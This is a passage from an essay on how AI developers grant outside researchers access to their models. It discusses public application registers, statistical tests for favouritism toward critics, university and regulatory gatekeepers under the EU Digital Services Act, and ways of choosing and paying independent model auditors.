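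OpenAI gives people even less information when it refuses them cyber access. It now calls the program Daybreak, and says that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and still getting a refusal, four or five times in a row. A colleague on the same team got in after a few tries on different devices. The researcher, who had first applied as an organization by mistake, suspected a bug. OpenAI's support staff first replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals", but later said they would continue reviewing the case through a support ticket. If the researcher was right about the bug, a reviewer with access to the application could probably have fixed it quickly.

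OpenAI has also removed some individuals' cyber access because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. This may have been sensible if the problem had let people through without proper checks, but anyone in the middle of a project lost time because of OpenAI's mistake.

Anthropic recommends reapplying when an applicant's circumstances have changed or she has stronger evidence. That works well if her application lacked a certificate, but if the reviewer misjudged her work, she may not know what to change. Embedded evaluators have a stronger position. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

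### What a register should record

Even a good appeals process wouldn't tell the psychologist whether the company treats other critics the same way. For that, she would need to see other people's applications. A register could record seven things about each one:

| Field | Example entry | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant, or type of applicant | Psychologist at a university | Whether some institutions do better than others |
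| Question and method | How often a chatbot helps teenagers hide eating disorders, tested in long conversations | Which topics and methods the company turns down |
| Access sought | API credits, with filters switched off | Whether it mainly refuses deeper access |
| Decision | Rejected | How approval rates compare |
| Reason | Outside the program's priorities | Whether it applies that reason consistently |
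| Time taken | 74 days | Whether critics wait longer |
| Publication that followed | None | Whether approved studies come out |

In the example of the developer with 20 places, the second field would have revealed the preference for short exchanges.

The company should add each application to the register on arrival, so that it can't leave out the ones it never answers. It should also record withdrawals, because a long delay can make a researcher give up without being refused.

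### Registers of medical data

Drug companies share data about individual patients in their clinical trials through a website called ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Outside researchers apply with a proposal, which goes through initial checks and then to an independent panel. The site's *Metrics* page records what happened to the 757 proposals it had received by April 1, 2024:

| Stage | Proposals |
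|---|---|
| Submitted since May 2013 | 757 |
| Met the initial requirements | 593 |
| Approved by the panel, some with conditions | 484 |
| Reached a signed data sharing agreement | 384 |
| Had data ready for the researcher | 374 |
| Led to a publication | 129 |

The panel rejected 91 proposals or told the researchers to resubmit. Another 26 failed the initial checks, only two of them because of a possible conflict of interest or competitive risk. That makes 117 refusals, but 211 proposals ended before a signed agreement because the researchers withdrew or stopped responding. Some may have lost interest or funding, and others may have tired of the process. A register that listed only approvals and refusals would have omitted these 211 proposals.

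The page also counts 24 projects that had produced no publication 18 months after the researchers' access ended. An AI register could do the same. Many studies fail, so a missing paper doesn't show that anyone suppressed the research, but it helps readers see which projects to ask about.

Researchers can also ask for trials that the companies haven't listed on the site, and *Metrics* shows how each company responded. By September 2022, GSK had responded positively for 216 of the 303 trials requested (71%), and Eisai for six of 67 (9%). Eisai's trials may have been harder to share for legal or practical reasons, so its lower rate doesn't prove that it was less willing. Still, anyone can see the difference and ask Eisai about it. A similar comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic isn't possible.

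Outsiders have used such records. A Duke Clinical Research Institute study of three data-sharing platforms, including this one, found that review panels had rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

The English health service keeps a larger register, NHS England's *Data Uses Register*, which covers the patient data it shares with other organizations. The privacy campaign group medConfidential republishes the entries in a more readable form in its *NHS Digital Data Release Register* and calculates how often the releases respected patients' choice to opt out. For August 2026, it counted 2,128 releases and found that 27% did. Because the register is public, critics could produce this embarrassing figure, and readers could see it alongside the official explanation for the other 1,551 releases, which is that they didn't include confidential data.

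The NHS register lists only data that was shared, so it can't show how often applications fail. It also covers less than it used to, because NHS England merged with NHS Digital in February 2023 and sharing within the merged organization now goes into a separate record. An AI developer could similarly shrink its register by moving researchers from a public program to private invitations, so a register would need to cover both.

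### Testing for favoritism

Suppose a register shows that a developer approved 8 of 40 applicants who had criticized it (20%) and 64 of 160 others (40%). Before accusing the developer of favoritism, a reader should check how easily chance could produce a gap that large.

The developer approved 72 of the 200 applicants, or 36%. If criticism made no difference, both groups would have the same underlying approval rate, and 36% is the best estimate of it. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then

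√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/40 + 1/160)) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 percentage points. The observed gap is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 2% of the time.

With a quarter as many applicants and the same approval rates, the register would list approvals for 2 of 10 critics and 16 of 40 others. The standard error would double to 17 points, making the 20-point gap only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the smaller register couldn't establish favoritism even if the company was favoring friendly researchers.

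Large programs wouldn't have this problem. Anthropic received thousands of applications each month in 2025, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* With 400 critics and 1,600 other applicants, a gap of about five percentage points between their approval rates would be two standard errors. Each company has only a handful of embedded evaluators, so statistics are useless for them and readers have to judge each decision by its reasons.

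#### Who counts as a critic?

The result depends on how applicants are classified. The developer shouldn't classify them, because it could make the gap disappear by relabeling a few people. Self-description is also unreliable, because some applicants would hide their past criticism and others might exaggerate it to make a refusal look like retaliation. It would be better for two outsiders to classify the applicants separately, without seeing the access decisions, and publish how often they disagreed.

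The outsiders would first need to define "critic". A critic could be someone who has published evidence of a serious flaw in the company's products, or someone whose proposed study might find one. The psychologist is a critic only under the second definition. The outsiders should publish their definition before they see the results, because otherwise they could try several and report whichever gave the largest gap.

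Honest labeling mistakes can also shrink the measured gap. Suppose the outsiders label ten of the 40 critics as ordinary applicants, and ten ordinary applicants as critics. If the mislabeled applicants are approved at the same rates as the rest of their true groups, the register would list 10 of 40 "critics" and 62 of 160 others as approved. The gap would fall from 20 points to about 14, or 1.6 standard errors, even though the company's decisions had not changed.

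#### Differences in the proposals

Even a correctly measured gap may have an innocent explanation. In the table below, the developer approves half of the strong proposals and a tenth of the weak ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Critics approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals | 5 of 10 | 60 of 120 |
| Weak proposals | 3 of 30 | 4 of 40 |
| All proposals | 8 of 40 | 64 of 160 |

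The totals are the same as before, but the developer has shown no favoritism. The critics did worse because fewer of them wrote strong proposals. They might also have done worse because they asked for deeper access, which a company has better reasons to refuse. Conversely, if the critics' proposals were better than everyone else's, equal approval rates could hide discrimination against them.

Analysts therefore need to compare critics with other applicants whose proposals were about as good and who wanted similar access. They shouldn't rely on the developer's own scores, because a reviewer who dislikes a critic may give her a low score and then reject her for it. Adjusting for the score would make that rejection look fair. Outside reviewers could instead score a sample of proposals with the names removed, though they might recognize some applicants, and a proposal's topic can reveal that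 it is critical.

If a large gap remained after all this, it would be good evidence that the company treats critics differently, though not that anyone meant to punish them, and the company would still have to explain it.

### What a register could miss or expose

A register can't include people who never apply. If a company's reputation for rejecting critics has deterred everyone except a few with outstanding proposals, those few may be approved, and the approval rates will look fair. Only something like the confidential survey described earlier could find the people who were deterred.

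A company can also give reasons for a rejection that look neutral, and readers can test some of them. If it rejects the psychologist's study as "outside the program's priorities" after approving three other studies of teenagers' health, the explanation looks weak. "Insufficient detail" is harder to check without reading the proposal.

Some rules exclude critical questions while treating every applicant alike. Gasherbrum Bio, which is developing an obesity drug, says in *Oral small molecule GLP-1 receptor agonist aleniglipron* that it doesn't grant outside requests for patient data to re-evaluate safety and efficacy endpoints already covered in the product's labeling. Internal advisers review requests, and a panel might arbitrate if they refuse one. If an AI developer had such a rule, its register could show identical approval rates for critics and everyone else, because nobody could get approval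 to check its claims. Publishing the rule would at least let people object to it.

Applicants also have reasons to dislike a register. A rival could copy an unpublished idea, and few researchers want the public to know that a company turned them down. Novo Nordisk, a drug company that shares trial data, publishes the number of complete requests it has received, but gives titles and plain-language summaries only for those it approved. This protects unsuccessful applicants but hides what they wanted to study. An AI developer could list rejected proposals by broad topic, wait a year before publishing the details, and name only the applicants who agree. In a small field, however, even an entry as brief as "psychologist, eating disorders" might identify the applicant.

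Broad categories still allow useful comparisons if they cover all applicants. *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* reports that one project approved 1,382 of 1,506 requests for its data. Of the approved requests, 1,213 came from universities and research institutes and 32 from drug companies. The same breakdown for the other 124 requests would let readers compare approval rates between categories without learning who applied.

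Detailed reasons could also help attackers. If a fraudster learned that his passport had passed but his employer's website had not, he could build a better website. This is a good argument for OpenAI's secrecy about its cyber checks. A register for cybersecurity or biology could give only general grounds, like those Anthropic published in October, while a reviewer handling an appeal would see the full explanation. The argument is much weaker for ordinary research credits, because an applicant who learns that her sample was too small and proposes a larger one is only improving her study.

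Finally, filling in the register takes staff time. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com received 757 proposals in almost 11 years, far fewer than Anthropic said it received in a single month. If a company got 2,000 applications a month and spent ten minutes writing a reason for each rejection, it would need about 330 hours a month, or two full-time employees. Choosing a reason from a fixed list might take a minute, which would cut the work to about 33 hours, and software could copy most of the other fields from the application form. The company could write longer explanations only for applicants who ask.

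## Independent bodies that decide who gets access

A register can expose a developer's unfair decisions, but the developer still decides who gets access. Longpre and colleagues also proposed that companies let an outside party choose the researchers.

### Delegated authorization

Under delegated authorization, a developer gives a trusted organization access to its models, and the organization decides which researchers may use them. The organization could be a university, a public body or a nonprofit. Longpre and colleagues based the idea on API keys, the codes that identify an account each time it queries a model. Each organization would have its own keys, so the developer could trace any suspicious query to the organization whose key was used. The organization could admit any researcher it chose, but it would be responsible for any misuse.

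The psychologist would then apply to her university instead of the developer. A committee there would read her plan and give her a key. If an automated system flagged her prompts about skipped meals, the developer could call the university, which would already know about her research. This would work best if each researcher had a separate key, so the university could cut off one person for breaking the rules without stopping everyone else's work.

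The developer would also save staff time. A university can easily confirm that someone works there, and Longpre and colleagues expected organizations to review applications in exchange for a larger role in red teaming. The developer would still decide which models the keys gave access to and, unless someone prevented it, which organizations held the keys.

Longpre and colleagues saw that a company could abuse its choice of partner organizations by picking very few or leaving out critical ones. They therefore suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI developers already donate credits, should help choose the partners. They wanted these to include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. One author worked at EleutherAI and most of the others at universities, so they were proposing to give power to organizations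 like their own. The proposal may still be good, but people from other kinds of organizations should also have a say in the choice.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a single national or international review board as an alternative to many separate committees. The board would encourage coordination when developers release foundation models, the large models on which other products run, to outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues, two of whom helped write the earlier proposal, describe the board as one that would review requests for deeper access.

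A single board could build expertise that few universities have, for example in the risks of fine-tuning. But a researcher it rejected would have no other way to get access. If several organizations controlled access, she might be able to join a project at another one.

Having several gatekeepers also helps if their biases differ. In the earlier example, a developer's preference for short exchanges cut the expected number of reports of a flaw from 8 to 4.8. Suppose instead that four universities each fill five of the 20 places. Two of them prefer short exchanges and admit four researchers who use them and one who simulates long conversations. The other two do the reverse. Together they admit ten researchers of each kind, and the expected number of reports returns to 8. If all four preferred short exchanges, it would be only 5.6. A developer could produce that result by choosing which universities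 fill the places, without rejecting any researchers itself.

### The University of Michigan and Meta

Longpre and colleagues pointed to the University of Michigan as a working example. In 2022 the university and Meta partnered to support a new Social Media Archive (SOMAR) (University of Michigan, *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*, 2022). The archive is part of the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), which is based at the university.

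ICPSR then began vetting researchers who wanted to use the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta’s API Products* said every application had to go through an independent review. Applicants had to belong to a qualified institution. Meta's *Get access* said the purpose was a "fair and independent" process, and that ICPSR would notify both Meta and the applicant if it approved an application. If ICPSR told Meta only about approvals, a critic could apply and be rejected without Meta knowing.

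Michigan also took over the review of results before release, a job that AI developers usually keep for themselves. Researchers can analyze Meta's data in the university's Virtual Data Enclave, a secure computing environment. Before they take any results out, SOMAR's staff check whether the results could disclose protected information. SOMAR's *FAQ* tells researchers to allow at least ten business days for this before a deadline. A third party could do the same for reports on AI models, and it would have less reason than the developer to treat an embarrassing result as confidential.

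But Michigan can only grant access to the data Meta provides. Even if it approved every critic who applied, they could still search only a library of public posts. In Meta's 2020 election studies, the academics on one paper lacked data about who was connected to whom, and an independent admissions committee could not have given it to them.

Cost can also exclude people. Since March 2026, SOMAR has charged new users of the enclave $1,000 to set up and $371 a month, so a two-month study costs $1,742 and a year-long one costs $5,452. The fees pay for security, storage and staff, so they may be fair, but a student without a grant may not be able to pay them.

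The arrangement has also changed. By April 2026, SOMAR's application guide directed people who wanted access to the Content Library to Meta's own Research Tools Manager. Once approved, they could work in Michigan's enclave or in a secure environment run by Meta. Michigan may still vet the applications, but if they reach Meta first, the company can see everyone who applies. Researchers who can't afford Michigan's fees may also have to do their analysis on Meta's system.

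Meta's support for the archive is another reason for caution, since a gatekeeper that depends on a company may be reluctant to displease it. There is no evidence that this affected any of Michigan's decisions. But the university ran a voluntary scheme, which a company can redesign or end at any time.

### One application under European law

Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to apply for non-public data from large online platforms and search engines. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers can use the data to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections, public health and children.

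National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the researchers. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described what happened when their team applied. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Its requests included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules.

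The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. They filed with the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of seven tests:

- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
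- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data and time periods they asked for.
- They had not explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

They failed the first test because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the authority assesses only documents in English or Irish.

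Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blamed themselves for the rejection. They had applied before much of the official guidance came out, and had written the application like a grant proposal. They now think researchers should treat applying as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They did receive specific reasons for the rejection, which Anthropic does not promise to scientists whose applications for credits fail.

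If the application had succeeded, the regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand stating which data to provide, by what date and under what conditions. It would also have published a summary. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the remaining steps, and Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* gives the limit for requests to amend:

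| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to issue a reasoned request | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask to amend the request, and decide on the amendment | Company, then regulator | 30 days in total |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days after the regulator's decision |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Company and regulator | 20 working days after the company asks |
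| Complete the mediation | Company and regulator, sometimes with the researcher | 40 working days |

TikTok could have asked for an amendment on two grounds: that it didn't have the data, or that providing the data would create a significant vulnerability in its security or the protection of its confidential information. For example, it might have argued that people could use its internal guidelines to evade its rules. The regulator would then have considered how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether safeguards such as a secure computing environment would be enough to prevent it.

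If TikTok had disagreed with the regulator's decision, it could have asked for mediation, but it would have had to pay all the costs. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree. Either side can also go to court at any point.

Without extensions or a lawsuit, these steps could together take about 33 weeks. OpenAI can retire a model faster than that, so a researcher studying a particular version of ChatGPT could lose access to it before she received the data. Still, OpenAI can't block a request simply by refusing it, as it can in every voluntary program.

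The rules also encourage publication by requiring researchers who apply under Article 40 to promise to make their results available free of charge. Sensitive data may complicate publication. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that peer reviewers might have no right to see the data behind a paper, which would make its findings hard to check.

### No approvals, but some fines

By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applicants mostly wanted data from social media companies, and some were interested in AI features. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access.

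Four months later, there were still no approvals. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a keynote that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave on September 16, more than ten months after the portal opened. Weller said that regulators read applications very closely and went through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

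The process is new, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's application had real faults, so the lack of approvals doesn't show that regulators are hostile to critical research. But the researchers are no better off than if a company had ignored them. Currently, a researcher would get data or credits sooner from a developer's own program than through Article 40.

Platforms handle applications for public data themselves, under a different part of Article 40, and their approval rates differ widely. Bruns reported in another set of notes that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The gap is large enough to raise the question of whether X was applying the law fairly, though the two companies may have received proposals of different quality.

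On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). One breach was obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had restricted eligibility, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting public data automatically. The Commission also decided that platforms can't use high prices to restrict research or reject researchers because of their affiliation.

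In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* reported the Commission's view that their procedures might leave researchers with "partial or unreliable data". TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law and asked regulators to explain how to follow both laws, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. This request is reasonable, because a company shouldn't have to guess which law it will be penalized for breaking.

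Enforcement is slow. The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening its case. All of these cases are also about public data. But fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is a serious threat, and Michigan had no comparable way to make Meta cooperate.

#### ChatGPT joins the list

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Weller called this odd, but explained that ChatGPT now includes search and that the Act has no category for large AI services.

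The psychologist's subject fits the law well, because the systemic risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Through Article 40 she could ask how often real users bring up hiding meals, and how OpenAI's tests of new features affected the answers. She can't learn either from simulated conversations. Real conversations are so private that she would probably have to work in a secure environment or accept totals instead of transcripts.

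Article 40 covers only data, so it wouldn't give her credits, an exemption from OpenAI's usage policy or access to an unreleased model. It also doesn't yet help anyone studying a chatbot that the Commission hasn't designated. Regulators haven't yet had to decide which of ChatGPT's data to open to researchers.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators of new models

Developers choose a few specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo, to examine unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by researchers at more than two dozen organizations, would make this work more like financial auditing. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with outside standards. Their work would cover the whole company and extend to social harms such as self-harm.

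The proposal includes four "assurance levels", which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the leading companies should aim for soon, auditors would see more and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, even an auditor with no ties to the company would have to take some of its claims on trust.

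#### Licensing and assignment

One option is to require a license to evaluate frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation program with several tiers and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The proposal is based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges.

Licensing can remove incompetent or dishonest evaluators, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones gets the job. Listed companies in the US still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI developer with the same freedom could look for the most lenient evaluator on the approved list. The proposal would make this harder by standardizing the terms of engagement, making evaluators disclose financial ties, and requiring people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. The waiting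 period could be a serious drawback in a field with so few experts.

If a public body assigned evaluators, a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Suppose two of ten licensed evaluators are lenient. A developer that chooses for itself can hire one of those two every year. If a lottery assigns the evaluator each year, the chance of getting a lenient one is 20%, and the chance of getting one two years in a row is 4%.

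A lottery has drawbacks too. It might send biologists to inspect a monitoring system, so it would have to draw only from evaluators with the right expertise. Some subjects may have only one or two such evaluators. A new evaluator each year would also lose time learning how the company works. Assigning each evaluator for three years would reduce that problem, but it would also keep a lenient evaluator in place for longer.

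#### Who pays

When a developer pays an evaluator directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture, the evaluator has a reason to keep its client happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. One is a pooled fund that would collect a fee set by a formula from each developer and pay the evaluators, so a developer that disliked a report couldn't punish the evaluator by withholding payment.

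The EU already funds some of its oversight this way. Very large platforms and search engines pay the European Commission an annual supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X, for example, helps pay for its own supervision but can't choose a more lenient regulator.

A pool would still need independent managers. If the developers ran the fund together, they could cut off funding to an evaluator that had criticized all of them. Government funding would avoid that danger, but an evaluator might lose its budget after an election, or face pressure to go easy on a company that the government saw as a national champion. An evaluator funded by donations wouldn't need the developers' money, but it would depend on its donors. A mixture of sources is probably safest, because no single funder could shut an evaluator down.

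Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who funds it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it can't do its assessment unless OpenAI gives it access. An evaluator in that position might soften a report to keep its access, even if the developer paid it nothing. Independent funding would therefore work much better if an independent body also assigned the evaluator, which would require a law or binding agreement that made the developer give access to whoever was assigned.

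Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business if audits became normal. But the proposal would also create a body that could put these organizations out of business for poor work, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for it.

### How an independent gatekeeper can go wrong

#### Too much caution

Under delegated authorization, a university would answer for its researchers' misuse but might gain little from their successes. If it thinks a project has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to misuse that would cost it $2 million, approving the project has an expected cost of $2,000. The university would therefore expect to save money by refusing the project, even if the research would be worth $50,000 to the public but nothing to the university. Its committee might reject more good research than the developer did.

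The agreement could make the university liable only if it skipped agreed checks, such as confirming a researcher's identity and reading her plan. The university would still have a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't need to reject sound proposals for fear of liability. The agreement could also cap how much the university would have to pay.

A regulator can become cautious because it expects to be sued. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn applicants that a company can challenge a data request in court, so the regulator has to be able to defend every detail. Matheson, an Irish law firm, was briefing clients on the process before Coimisiún na Meán had issued any requests. Checking applications thoroughly makes sense given this risk, but it delays researchers. Clear examples of successful applications would help both regulators and researchers.

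#### Academic favoritism

A university committee might favor researchers it knows, just as a company might, because professors also have friends, former students and rivals. A competitor could end up judging the psychologist's proposal. Requiring an institutional affiliation also excludes some people entirely. Michigan wanted applicants from qualified institutions, and Article 40 requires affiliation with a research organization, so an independent artist like Southen would probably be ineligible under both.

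Goanta and Iamnitchi's case offers a little evidence that insiders don't always get access. The regulator turned their team down even though two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how to carry out Article 40. But the regulator's detailed requirements favor universities with plenty of lawyers and data protection staff, so a small college could submit an equally good study and fail on the paperwork.

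Conflict-of-interest rules can limit personal favoritism. Under the EU's procedure, any outside experts regulators consult must have no ties to the applicants or the company. A gatekeeper could also hold a lottery among proposals that met a minimum standard, which would leave less room for favors. Some of the organizations holding keys could be journalists' groups or nonprofits that sponsor independent researchers, so that people without an institution could also get access.

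#### Poor access for approved researchers

Even an independent body that grants access fairly can't help a researcher much if the developer gives her incomplete data or an unreliable connection. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the Digital Services Act's failure to define "data" by taking it to mean ready-made, anonymous totals, which are of little use to someone who needs to read what people wrote.

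The EU's procedure is meant to prevent this. Companies must publish catalogs of their data, but researchers may also ask for data the catalogs leave out. Companies should also provide documentation such as changelogs, and shouldn't restrict the software that researchers use. But Weller said in September that the catalogs were still superficial, so researchers had to imagine what data a company might hold before they could ask for it.

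With AI models, a gatekeeper could run some checks itself, such as sending the same thousand prompts through a researcher's key and an ordinary account each week. If the model refused far more often through the researcher's key, or its answers suddenly changed, the gatekeeper could ask the developer why. This would catch some problems that a researcher working alone might mistake for a finding, but it would not reveal what the developer had left out of its internal records.

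### A narrow security veto

Developers have good reasons not to hand over every access decision. A university committee may not know that an unreleased model is unusually good at designing pathogens, and the developer may not be able to tell it without spreading dangerous information. The committee may also not know about an attack the developer has just noticed on its systems. And if an impostor fooled the university and misused the model, the public would blame the developer.

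An unlimited veto, though, would let the developer choose its critics again. Article 40's amendment procedure is a model for a narrower veto. A company can object only on limited grounds and must support its objection with evidence, and the regulator decides. The European Commission also states that commercial considerations are not automatic grounds for refusing data, though they can justify stricter conditions on access.

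Suppose a biologist wants to test a model without its usual safeguards, and an independent gatekeeper approves her request. The developer objects that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and confidentially shows the gatekeeper its test results. The gatekeeper might then require her to work at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection. She could still answer her question, and the developer would have much less to fear.

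If the developer objected to the psychologist's study because the transcripts would contain harmful advice, the gatekeeper would ask who was likely to be hurt. The teenagers in her study are simulated, and she could keep the most harmful passages out of her paper. The gatekeeper would give no weight to an objection that the headlines would damage the company.

Researcher access to AI would need a faster procedure than Article 40's. In an emergency, a developer should be able to suspend a researcher's key immediately, but the rules could require it to justify the suspension to the gatekeeper within a few days or restore the key. If only part of a study were in dispute, the researcher could start on the rest.

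A developer might still call every unwelcome study a security risk. Charging the developer for mediation, as the EU does, would discourage a few weak objections, but the cost would be trivial for a company the size of OpenAI. A public register of every objection and its outcome, with sensitive details removed, would be more effective. If a gatekeeper rejected most of a developer's objections to critical studies but upheld most of its objections to other studies, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the developer was misusing its right to object.

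The body that decides who gets access must also be able to enforce its decisions. Under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a platform in Ireland must give a vetted researcher access once the regulator has issued a reasoned request, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses. A university with a voluntary agreement could only complain publicly or withdraw, and the developer could then look for a more agreeable university.
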